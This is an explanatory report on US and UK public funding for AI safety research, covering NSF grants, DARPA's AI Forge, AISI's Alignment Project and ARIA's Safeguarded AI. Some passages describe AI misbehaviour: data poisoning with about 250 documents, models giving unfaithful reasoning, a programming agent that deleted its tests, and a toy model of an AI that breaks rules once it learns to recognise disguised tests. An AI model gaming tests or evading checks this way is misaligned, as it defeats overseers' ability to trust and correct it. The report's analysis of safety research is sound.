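NSF announced the first round of grants, $10.9 million for 11 projects, on 31 October 2023, about five months after the deadline. Going by NSF's published summaries, the projects' main subjects were as follows.

| Main subject | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling and supervising robots, vehicles and power grids | 4 | Princeton; Virginia Tech with UC Berkeley; Illinois with South Carolina; Pennsylvania with UC Berkeley |
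| Testing and verifying autonomous systems | 2 | Virginia; Nebraska-Lincoln with Augusta |
| Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees | 2 | Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin-Madison |

Eight of the 11 projects were about physical systems or reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training that roboticists often use. None was mainly about interpretability, although the call had invited it, and none was about adversarial robustness, because it was excluded. Nearly all the projects addressed robustness in the looser sense of coping with rare or unfamiliar conditions. The Virginia team, for example, planned to generate unusual but realistic traffic situations until a vehicle's software failed, then repair it.

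The Illinois and South Carolina project shows what control theory can offer. Its title promises "guaranteed tubes". A tube is a region around the planned path that the machine will not leave:

‖x(t) − x\*(t)‖ ≤ ρ at every time t,

where x is the actual path, x\* the planned one and ρ the tube's radius. If no obstacle lies within ρ of the plan, the machine cannot hit one. The proof depends on limits to how wrong the machine's model of the world can be, which engineers can often estimate for a drone. For a chatbot it isn't clear what the planned path would be, let alone the distance from it. The two projects on generative AI had to start further back. Harvard's was to develop theory for checks and fail-safes, and the UCLA team's was to verify and enforce constraints on what a model generates.

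NSF made a second set of awards in 2024, including Zhao and Zhang's and the one for the joint project with the borrowed wording. CPS-VO also lists a Purdue University project on finding and repairing faults that appear in autonomous vehicles when a collision is close. A University of Delaware project on self-driving cars probably belongs to the same round, since it was not among the first 11. Three of these four projects are about autonomous machines, much like the first round.

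NSF planned about nine awards per round, with up to five of at most $800,000 and up to four of at most $1.5 million, for a maximum of $10 million. In the first round it made 11, averaging just under $1 million. That left $9.1 million of the planned $20 million, enough for nine more at the same average, but NSF does not seem to have published a total for the second round. Adding up database entries takes care because each university in a joint project has its own record. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, for instance, is Augusta University's entry for its joint project with Nebraska.

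Open Philanthropy's $5 million was most likely part of the $20 million. Good Ventures normally pays for the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so the two names probably refer to one contribution. If so, taxpayers supplied about $15 million. This may not all have been new money for safety, since NSF already funded research on cyber-physical systems and some of the same professors would probably have won grants for similar work without the programme.

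### What came of it

The Delaware team's publications show that research under a grant can range well beyond the project's title. *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, the project's page on the Deep-REAL laboratory's website, lists a paper on assessing risk in driving, several on whether image models are right for the right reasons, and one on explaining the diagnosis of tumours. The team also released more than 4,000 written rationales for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, so that others can train models to give correct answers for correct reasons. Counting project titles would therefore miss some interpretability research, though not all of that research should be credited to NSF. One of the papers appeared at a 2024 computer-vision conference whose deadline fell in March, two months after NSF's second call closed, so the team had probably finished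 most of the work before any money arrived.

*Science of Safe AI* describes the limits of these methods. Formal verification provides the strongest guarantees, but it scales badly. A popular test case, ACAS Xu, is a set of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with only about 300 artificial neurons. For large language models, the participants found strong bounds hard to achieve in practice. They also warned that a system designed around exaggerated worst cases may become so cautious that it is less safe. They noted that much robustness research still assumes small changes to an image's pixels, when the real problem is rain or fog. On interpretability, they observed that some studies do not go beyond toy examples, and that knowing which internal circuit produces a behaviour can help an attacker as well as a defender.

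The participants also made the common argument that safety research needs public money because safety is hard to turn into revenue. The argument is doubtful for chatbot accuracy but more convincing for the theory behind safety guarantees, which may take a decade to reach a product.

NSF would consider the programme a success if developers could explain informally why a system is safe to deploy and then support that explanation with rigorous evidence. Developers of small flight controllers can sometimes do this, but nobody can yet do it for a general-purpose language model, and $20 million in grants was unlikely to change that.

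### Academic safety research in 2025 and 2026

NSF has since archived *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. It always planned to run two rounds, so this does not by itself show that the agency lost interest. The projects continue for now, and some of the 2024 awards run until September 2027. The awards are standard grants, which normally commit the whole sum at the start and so protect projects from later budget cuts, though not from cancellation.

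In 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for fiscal 2026, while keeping AI spending roughly level. Congress refused and in January 2026 approved $8.75 billion. By then NSF had cancelled more than 1,500 existing grants that it said no longer fitted its priorities, many of them on diversity or misinformation. In the summer of 2025 it also suspended about 300 grants at UCLA, which hosted one of the first-round safety projects, until a federal judge ordered it to restore them.

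Safety researchers had some reason to worry, although NSF did not single out their field. NSF reviewers score every proposal on its "broader impacts", and in 2023 the agency's examples of these began with the participation of women, minorities and disabled people in science. Applicants wrote their proposals with this in mind. NSF's summary of the UCLA project mentions preventing bias and discrimination, and Zhao and Zhang planned to offer a new course to students from underrepresented groups. Promises that had helped a proposal in 2023 could make the grant look suspect two years later. This uncertainty may matter more than a 3% budget cut to a doctoral student choosing a subject.

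NSF still funds the field through other grants. In 2024 it gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform on which academics can run experiments on the internal computations of large language models. This grant is nearly as large as the whole first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and it probably does more for interpretability, because few university laboratories own the hardware to run such models. Researchers can't use the platform to study the internal computations of a model whose developer keeps the parameters secret.

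Individual researchers can also win money in open competitions. George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026) reports that Ziyu Yao, who had attended the 2025 workshop, received $674,100 over five years to study the internal mechanisms of language models. The award comes from NSF's general scheme for early-career faculty, so her proposal competed with proposals on other subjects. It provides about $135,000 a year, which will support one or two students.

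NSF's largest commitments go to its AI institutes, multi-university centres that typically receive about $20 million each over five years. Most apply AI to a field or train people in it. Those in NSF's *AI Institutes Hill Day Booklet* (2023) include centres for cyber defence, care at home and adult learning. The one closest to safety is the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland. NSF and NIST gave it $20 million, as much as the entire budget planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

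TRAILS mostly studies people and institutions. Ventsias (2026) describes its fourth round of seed grants, which gave a little over $515,000 to five projects. One team will try to make the vision-language models in drones faster and more reliable. Three others will study how people's values shape their reactions to AI failures, how people express trust in AI, and how local governments put principles into practice. The fifth will design a four-course certificate in AI for public health. Auditors will need some of this knowledge, but little of it would help anyone find out why a model misbehaves. NSF no longer reserves money for that kind of research through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and the nearest thing to a successor is DARPA's AI Forge.

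## AI Forge, the US programme on interpretability, control and robustness

AI Forge pays university teams in the United States for one-year projects on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA and NSF developed it together, with CAISI as a close partner. It promises researchers the use of frontier-scale models and computing power, which NSF's earlier safety grants did not offer.

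### From the AI Action Plan to the launch

The programme began as a one-sentence recommendation in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. The sentence, which DARPA reproduces in its roadmap for AI Forge, recommended a programme led by DARPA with CAISI and NSF "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". The plan's reason was that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake.

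The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) lists other recommendations in the plan that affect research funding. NIST, CAISI, NSF and the Department of Energy should build up the country's capacity to evaluate AI systems. Academics should get more computing power through the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool that NSF opened as a pilot in 2024. The White House science office should write a new strategy to guide federal spending on AI research. The recommendations came without budgets, so agencies had to find the money themselves or ask Congress for it.

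Under the same plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. While NSF was cancelling grants on some of those subjects, interpretability and control research kept official support, probably because officials saw it as a way to make AI dependable enough for military use.

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier developers and the chief AI officers of more than 15 agencies in the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the intelligence community. DARPA says the participants agreed on the research challenges. It does not name the eight companies or mention universities, which were to do the research, among the participants. On 1 June DARPA and NSF launched the programme and published a roadmap of 15 challenges, five each on interpretability, control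 and robustness.

### CAISI and its new names

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. The House Science Committee lists six tasks he gave it. CAISI is industry's main contact in government for AI testing and research, and it makes voluntary agreements with developers. It evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, compares American with foreign systems, and coordinates with other agencies that run evaluations. It also helps NIST write guidelines and promote American positions on international standards. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged its main role more or less unchanged.

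CAISI's agreements with AI developers are probably its most useful asset for a programme like AI Forge. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let CAISI test models before and after release and do joint research. Few university teams could negotiate such access themselves. DARPA does not say whether AI Forge's researchers will benefit from these agreements.

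CAISI's priorities have moved further from safety than its list of tasks suggests. In March, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's five focus areas as supporting the adoption of AI in the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work the administration wants done. It proposes a new national laboratory that would build on CAISI's expertise.

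The centre's name changed again in autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the new name and again describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, so the new name poorly describes what CAISSI tests. AI Forge has kept "AI" in its name.

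### How a university gets an award

DARPA first asked universities what they could do. Its *AI Forge Program* (2026) gave them three weeks in June to send one reply of up to eight pages, authorised by a senior administrator. Each university had to rank the three subjects by interest and say whether it had ever completed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of selection. DARPA told universities unwilling to share intellectual property not to reply. It received nearly 130 responses, which it describes as evidence of urgent nationwide demand. That number may overstate demand, because a reply committed a university to nothing and few research offices would ignore an invitation from DARPA.

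The next step is to join the programme's forum, which is on a platform run by the company GovSignals. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions and describes the process. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that handles the applications and awards, sends forum members a solicitation. Each university may respond with one abstract of at most five pages, on one challenge. If an institution sends several, only the first that meets the rules counts.

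Riverside Research sends the abstracts to a Governing Council, which invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day. A leader of each team presents the project, in person or online, and the university normally pays for the trip. The council then picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Each award, called a Project Venture, runs for 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

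DARPA expected to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but it capped awards in the first cycle at $1.5 million, including overhead. At an overhead rate of 55% of direct costs, which is about normal for a large research university, roughly $970,000 remains for salaries, students and travel. Computing does not count towards the cap. Applicants estimate the cloud computing or model credits they need, with no fixed limit per project. In return, teams are expected to release their results under a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone, including developers, reuse the work.

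The limit of one abstract keeps the council's workload small and stops a few famous departments from submitting a large share of the entries. It also moves much of the selection into university research offices. Administrators at a university with five strong groups have to choose one before any outside expert reviews the proposals, while a university with only one weak group can submit that group's proposal. Groups that aren't chosen can still join another university's bid as partners, because GovSignals gives no limit on how many abstracts may list the same co-leader.

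### Three of the original challenges

One interpretability challenge asks how to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals. Suppose an agent orders spare parts for a fleet of trucks. On day 2 it misreads a supplier's table and notes that filters come singly, when they come in boxes of 100. On day 9 it orders 500 boxes. The order looks like the mistake, but it follows sensibly from a bad note. One way to confirm this is to rerun the episode many times from day 2, with and without the bad note, and calculate

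effect of step k = P(failure | step k as it happened) − P(failure | step k corrected).

If the agent orders far too much in 90% of the reruns with the bad note and in 5% of those with a corrected note, the note's effect is 85 percentage points. Testing every step of a 300-step episode this way, with even 50 corrected reruns per step, would take 15,000 runs. The method can also miss redundant causes. If the agent copied the wrong figure into two notes, correcting either one alone may change nothing. DARPA therefore wants better methods, along with tools that monitor deployed systems and keep verifiable records, because an episode can't be replayed unless it was logged. Outside auditors often lack access to a model's internals, so this work would be useful to them.

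DARPA defines AI control more broadly than most researchers do. Its definition covers techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent, so much alignment research is eligible. The first control challenge starts from two kinds of failure. In goal misspecification, the training objective does not capture what people wanted, as with the programming agent that deleted its tests. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns something that works in training but goes badly wrong in a new situation. DARPA wants models that can detect the limits of their own competence and ask for guidance when the stakes are high, and it wants tests showing that they do so reliably. A model that asks about everything would be safe but useless, so a good test has to count unnecessary questions as well as cases where the model should have asked but didn't.

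The first robustness challenge concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data. The goal is to train a model that stays safe even if nobody can find the bad data, whereas TrojAI's researchers looked for trojans in finished models. DARPA notes that a small, constant number of manipulated files can be enough to poison a model. Alexandra Souly and colleagues had found this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). About 250 planted documents put a simple backdoor into models of both 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text. Developers therefore cannot rely on a large volume of clean data to protect a model.

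DARPA suggests looking for ways to limit how much any suspect part of the data can influence the model. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi had proved such a limit for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). Their method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote. For example, 1,000 classifiers might vote on a road sign, with 700 choosing "stop" and 300 choosing "speed limit". One poisoned image can corrupt only the classifier trained on its part, which moves at most one vote from "stop" to "speed limit". An attacker would need at least 200 poisoned images to force a tie, so 199 cannot change the answer. But each classifier is trained on only a thousandth of the data. A language model trained on so little would be much worse, and running 1,000 of them to answer one question would be impractical.

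### The second list

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months, and the second list appeared within about four and a half months of the first. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges instead of 15 and adds assurance as a fourth subject.

| Subject | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes inside models; long-run failures seen from outside; automated explanations; agents; evaluating AI for science | Predicting emerging failures; establishing what caused them |
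| AI control | Steerability; provenance; secure sandboxing; intervention during operation; predictive evaluation | Enforcing authorised bounds; steerability as objectives change; controlling autonomous research |
| Adversarial robustness | Poisoned data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; continual learning; benchmarks | Withstanding adaptive adversaries; keeping AI secure and available through compromise |
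| Assurance | None | Verifying science beyond human expertise; maintaining assurance over time |

Some of the changes are tidying. The question of how to check scientific results that human experts can no longer judge has moved from interpretability, where it never fitted well, to assurance. The challenge on controlling AI systems that do research themselves is a bigger change, because in June the subject was only an example within the challenge on sandboxing.

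For auditors, the new challenge on maintaining assurance over time may be the most useful item. An auditor who examines a model in March can't vouch for it in June if the developer has updated it twice and connected it to new tools. Auditors need to know which evidence still holds after such changes and which tests to repeat. However, frequent revision of the list of challenges makes it harder for applicants to reapply. A team that was rejected in the first cycle may submit a revised idea only if it fits the current list, which no longer has a separate heading for continual learning, for example.

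### Money and winners

DARPA had closed the first cycle by late August 2026, when GovSignals still showed no active projects. DARPA's AI Forge page listed no winners in October, and the agency does not seem to have announced any by December.

DARPA does not seem to have published a budget for AI Forge. The only total in circulation comes from a Department of War press release on cooperation with NSF, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The release lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" but doesn't specify the number of years or the source of the money. If all of that went to awards at the first-cycle cap, it would fund 26 projects. The sum is twice what NSF planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but small next to the more than $1.5 billion that the Department of War expects to put into the Genesis Mission in fiscal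 2026 and 2027, according to MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative*.

### What a one-year project can do

Short projects in this field let DARPA drop a failed idea after spending $1.5 million on it and change its research questions before they become outdated, which was harder in its four-year programme on explainable AI. DARPA can also make awards quickly, as it did for 42 projects after hearing 77 presenters at a Pitch Day on AI and biotechnology (DARPA, 2024). AI Forge will probably be slower, because its council includes other agencies and each winner has to negotiate a subcontract.

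But a year is short for a university. Doctoral students usually need five years or more, and hiring a postdoc can easily take months. AI Forge expects teams to be nearly final by the time of the award, which favours large laboratories with staff already available. Ventsias (2026), in *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*, describes a defence grant on a more traditional timescale. It provides $7.5 million over five years for work on combining machine learning with logical reasoning. The University of Maryland's share, for research led by Feizi, is up to $1.4 million. That is almost as much as the AI Forge cap, but over five years instead of one.

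Twelve months is enough to build a benchmark, try a known method on a much larger model or write software for tracing an agent's failures. It is much less suitable for developing new theory, such as a usable limit on how much poisoned data can influence a language model. DARPA asks for both foundational research and a demonstration within the year, and most teams will probably have to choose between them. The agency hopes developers will then invest in promising work, but it has not committed to funding a second year.

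Access to models could make up for some of this, depending on what it includes. With model credits, researchers can send prompts and study the replies, which suits the challenge on long-run failures. Tracing the internal cause of a decision takes deeper access, which developers of closed models rarely give. Teams could do that work on models with public parameters, as academics already can on NSF's National Deep Inference Fabric. But this would not show whether the results hold for the most capable closed models. DARPA does not seem to have published the terms of access, so it is too early to credit the programme with solving the problem.

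### Who sets the agenda and who may take part

Many of the challenges, such as poisoned datasets, matter as much to a hospital or a bank as to an army. Still, the national-security framing affects what researchers may question. The original challenge on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use, is based on the view that the operational benefits outweigh the risks. That may be right for a drone whose enemy changes tactics every week. A hospital might sensibly prefer a fixed, tested model, and a researcher who thinks the same about drones would have trouble writing a proposal for that challenge. The programme's central hypothesis is that this research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. A project that found good reasons to delay a deployment would benefit the public but look like a failure by that measure.

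The nationality rules are a more immediate problem. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can join a team if the government approves them before the pitch phase. Both they and permanent residents must complete extra forms. People on temporary visas earn more than half of US computer science doctorates, so the rules prevent many promising young researchers from leading a project. Security screening is harder to justify here than for secret work, since GovSignals describes the research as fundamental and the results are supposed to be open to everyone, including foreign governments.

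Letting developers help set the agenda is the quickest way to avoid paying for research they would do anyway, because they know which problems they are already working on. But a company asked what it neglects may name work it would like somebody else to pay for, and leave out research that could make its own products look unsafe. The agenda does include some challenges that could do this, especially those on tracing failures without a developer's cooperation and on credible benchmarks.

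The companies' influence may extend beyond the agenda. DARPA warned universities that company representatives in the forum might read their replies, and it tells developers that AI Forge lets them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. DARPA's launch announcement said the forum, which includes companies, would fund, guide and manage the projects. It is unclear whether companies will contribute cash, as some do to the UK's Alignment Project, or only models and computing. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors but does not say who sits on the Governing Council or whether any developer has a vote. DARPA could easily clear this up by publishing the council's members and their conflicts of interest before it announces the first winners.

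## The UK's Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI programme

Two UK public bodies fund AI safety research, and they choose what to fund in nearly opposite ways. AISI's Alignment Project pools money from governments, companies and philanthropists, and its reviewers picked 60 projects from more than 800 applications. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government modelled on DARPA to back high-risk science, put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on one programme director's theory of how to make AI safe.

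### The Alignment Project's questions

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants to work on either AI control, which means preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, or alignment, which means designing systems that don't attempt them. The rest of the agenda lists questions by discipline, so an economist or a cryptographer can go straight to the relevant part. AISI wanted to attract people who had never worked on alignment. Some fields get much more detail than others. AISI says this mostly reflects what its staff and collaborators have studied so far and is not a ranking, but an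 applicant could reasonably treat the longer entries as the safer choice.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, is one outside discipline that can contribute. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Suppose one system claims that a 1,000-line calculation is correct. The judge can't check all of it, but the opponent can point to the line it disputes, and the judge checks only that line. Complexity theory implies that a judge with little time can settle surprisingly hard questions this way if both sides argue as well as possible. Real systems may not argue that well, and a dishonest one might build an argument so tangled that its opponent can detect that something is wrong but can't find the flaw. Whether some form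 of debate can overcome this problem is largely a mathematical question, which a professor who has never trained a language model could work on.

### How AISI chose the projects

Universities, nonprofits and companies worldwide could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, and sometimes more. Winners could also get cloud computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), advice from AISI's researchers and, for commercial ideas, introductions to venture capital investors.

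UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage application process. Applicants first sent an expression of interest, with at most 500 words on the problem and 200 on the budget. AISI scored these on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. The timetable allowed one week for scoring. With more than 800 submissions, AISI would have had to score well over 100 a day, so this screening was probably rough. Shortlisted teams then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a "research sponsor" assigned by AISI. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the proposals.

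The short first stage limited the work wasted on rejected proposals, since most losing teams had written only a few pages. It also let AISI's reviewers choose between groups at the same university, whereas AI Forge makes each university pick one. Sponsors can improve a proposal from someone new to the field, but they can also steer it towards what AISI already finds interesting.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries and that 101 were shortlisted. There were at least 800 applications, so the success rate was at most 7.5%. About one application in eight made the shortlist, and 59% of the shortlisted teams won funding. The winners are in only eight countries. The 41 shortlisted teams that were not funded could later serve as a comparison group for measuring the grants' effects.

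The average grant is harder to work out, because official pages differ on whether the £27 million the project had raised by February 2026 is the whole fund or the amount awarded in the first round. AISI's announcement calls it "total funding available", and the project's home page describes a fund of that size. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the first round alone awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. If that is right, the average was about £450,000 and the fund has spent nearly all its money. If AISI held some money back, the average was lower. The total may also include AWS's computing credits, which are worth less to a mathematician than the same sum in cash.

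AISI pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. This lets AISI stop funding a project that isn't working, which is hard to do when a grant is paid in full at the start. Payment in arrears is awkward for a new nonprofit that has to cover salaries before the money arrives, though AISI may make an advance payment in exceptional cases.

### Three of the projects

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system it calls Scientist AI. A standard language model learns from web pages without a reliable record of who wrote what and why. LawZero's system is meant to track where each statement came from and how far to trust it. For example, it would learn that a seller claims a pill cures cancer, rather than learning the claim as fact. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as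 little agency as possible, meaning it should have no aims of its own. The components communicate in ordinary language so people can follow their reasoning.

That last feature is useful only if the written reasoning determines the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that it may not. They gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but gave other reasons. LawZero would have to show that its design prevents this. The grant may also add less here than elsewhere, because LawZero began in 2025 with about $30 million from philanthropists.

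Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and colleagues are economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour. Part of their project is about memory, since a developer can make an AI system forget things, which an employer can't do to a person. A toy example shows why this could matter for AI control. Suppose a system gains g from breaking a rule on a real task and loses L if it does so in a disguised test. If a share q of its tasks are tests and it can't tell which, breaking the rule pays only when

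(1 − q) × g > q × L, which is the same as q < g / (g + L).

If the loss is nine times the gain, making more than one task in ten a test is enough to deter the system. But if the system remembers earlier tasks, it may learn to recognise tests, and then the calculation no longer holds. Economists' tools work best on agents that respond consistently to incentives, which language models often don't, so it's unclear how much of this theory will apply to them.

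Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Most optimisers behave roughly like a ball rolling downhill with friction. The ball stops in some valley, but nobody can predict which one. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca have developed a method in which the ball keeps its energy and doesn't stop. Physicists can calculate how likely such a ball is to be in each region, so researchers could in principle predict what kind of model the training will produce and make safer models more likely. The team must first show that the method works at a meaningful scale. If it also makes training faster, as the team hopes, developers will have a commercial reason to use it, but the grant will also have funded some capability research.

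None of the three projects is close to producing a finished safety measure. AISI announced the grants in February 2026, so it is too early to judge them by their results. Each team has to submit a final report, which AISI will compare with what the team agreed to deliver. Other funders would learn a lot if AISI published those comparisons, including the ones for projects that fell short.

### The missing second round and AISI's smaller grants

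In February 2026, AISI and ministers said that a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI had written on the project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run other academic grant programmes. AISI gives no reason, but if the first round used up the £27 million, little was left to award. Researchers who switched to alignment after the first call, planning to apply in the second, now have no such round to enter. This sort of interruption may harm a new field more than a smaller budget would.

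AISI has also run two smaller schemes. Its Systemic Safety Grants funded research on protecting hospitals, markets and other parts of society from AI failures. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that more than 300 teams applied and 20 won seed grants of up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million. More than 150 outside reviewers drew up a shortlist of 82, an expert panel assessed it, and AISI made the final choice. The University of Nottingham is working out how organisations could investigate AI incidents and learn from them, and Queen Mary University of London is studying safety in workplaces that adopt AI. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on four security problems, including criminals' attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In *Grants*, UK AISI asks applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without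 this funding", but every applicant will claim this and AISI can rarely check.

### Company money and independence

Some of the Alignment Project's money comes from the companies whose products it is supposed to make safer. Anthropic and AWS were among the founding partners, along with philanthropists and Canada's AI safety institute. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. AISI's announcement doesn't list the other companies' contributions.

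Accepting company money makes economic sense because developers can share the cost of research that none of them would pay for alone. A government institute can conveniently collect the money and choose the projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* similarly argues that developers have no particular advantage in exploratory and theoretical work, and that such work will matter more if today's main methods stop working as models improve. The new partners' money also seems to have made a real difference, since the original £15 million would have paid for only about 33 projects at £450,000 each.

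OpenAI also says that its grant did not influence how AISI selected projects and only allowed more of the approved ones to go ahead. The timing supports this, because applications closed in September 2025, five months before the grant became public. Timing is a weaker defence for Anthropic and AWS, which were already partners when the call opened. Under AISI's guidance, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". AISI does not say whether any company did so, or whether a low score from one could cause a proposal to be rejected.

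Among the project's advisers, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University joined OpenAI's board in 2024, Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. Experts in a small field nearly always have such ties, and the advisers' published role is to guide the research agenda. AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board made the grant decisions, but it doesn't name them or explain how it handled conflicts of interest.

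Ministers have said little publicly to answer this concern. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* quotes the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, calling the companies' support "invaluable" and doesn't mention safeguards. The best defence available is the selection process, which uses outside reviewers and a separate panel. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) quotes a more general warning from Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, that the UK should not depend too heavily on foreign technology firms. Civo competes with AWS and Microsoft, so Boost has an interest in saying this.

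The risk of company funders influencing research is probably small for most of what the project has funded so far. A theorem about debate poses little threat to OpenAI, and the company could do little to influence the result. A company would have more reason to interfere with research that tests its own models or compares them with a rival's. Applicants who want company money in a later round may avoid such topics without being asked. The Alignment Project is therefore poorly suited to the work that most needs public money, which is research whose results a developer might prefer not to see. AISI could keep that work in schemes that take no company money, and it could publish which partner paid for which project.

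A dispute at ARIA, a partner in the Alignment Project, showed that Parliament may expect more than internal safeguards against conflicts of interest. In September 2026 ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a job at Anthropic and planned to keep both roles. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that a government department had reviewed the arrangement and agreed that he would step back from any business where a conflict could arise. ARIA also buys a commercial licence from Anthropic, though the company said Clifford had no part in discussions about it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest, and within days Clifford announced his resignation as ARIA chair. Nobody has accused him of acting improperly. Onwurah has asked to see the conflict-of-interest assessments, and she could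 reasonably ask AISI for the same.

### The case for mathematical guarantees

ARIA's programme directors usually serve for three years, which can be extended by two. Like DARPA's programme managers, they start with an idea and have limited time to test it. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", thought that AI should come with mathematical guarantees like those that engineers expect of critical infrastructure.

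Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, starts from the limits of evaluations. As with GARD's tests of robustness, a good result covers little beyond the inputs that somebody tried. Users will ask different questions, or build the model into software that calls it thousands of times in ways nobody tested. Dalrymple wanted a stronger statement:

for every C in I, P(something unsafe happens, given C) ≤ p,

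where C is a set of starting conditions, I contains all the plausible ones and p is the largest acceptable risk. NSF's safety grants asked for guarantees of much the same kind. Dalrymple's addition was a plan for using frontier AI models to do most of the work of producing them.

He calls the result of his plan a "gatekeeper". First, AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise definition of harm. People audit both. Next, developers train an AI system to control the grid in a way that is easy to verify. Finally, another AI system searches for a proof that the controller keeps the risk below p, and the controller may run the grid only if it has a valid proof.

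The definition of harm takes some care. One of Dalrymple's examples limits the chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing:

P(a person comes to harm with the AI in control, but not if it does nothing) < 1/10,000.

This stops people from blaming the AI for a blackout that would have happened anyway. But an AI that does nothing would pass, so the specification also needs a standard for how well the system does its job.

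The plan also depends on proof certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. It takes some work to discover that 8,051 is not a prime number, but anyone who receives the certificate "83 × 97" can confirm it in a minute. For a grid, a certificate could be a danger score D for every possible state of the system, with three properties:

- D is never negative.
- D is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
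- Whatever state the system is in, the expected value of D at the next step is no higher than its present value.

If D starts at 0.001, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most one in 1,000. If the chance were higher, the average score would have to rise above 0.001, which the third property rules out. An AI system can search for D by any method, and nobody has to trust it, because a small, well-understood program checks the three properties. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to deceive the checker, its certificate will fail.

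Dalrymple hoped that this would protect power grids and also show governments and developers that AI with guarantees was nearly as useful as AI without them. They might then agree to use the most powerful systems only inside a gatekeeper. According to a simple model in his paper, they would have a reason to stick to the agreement if the approach matured in under 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

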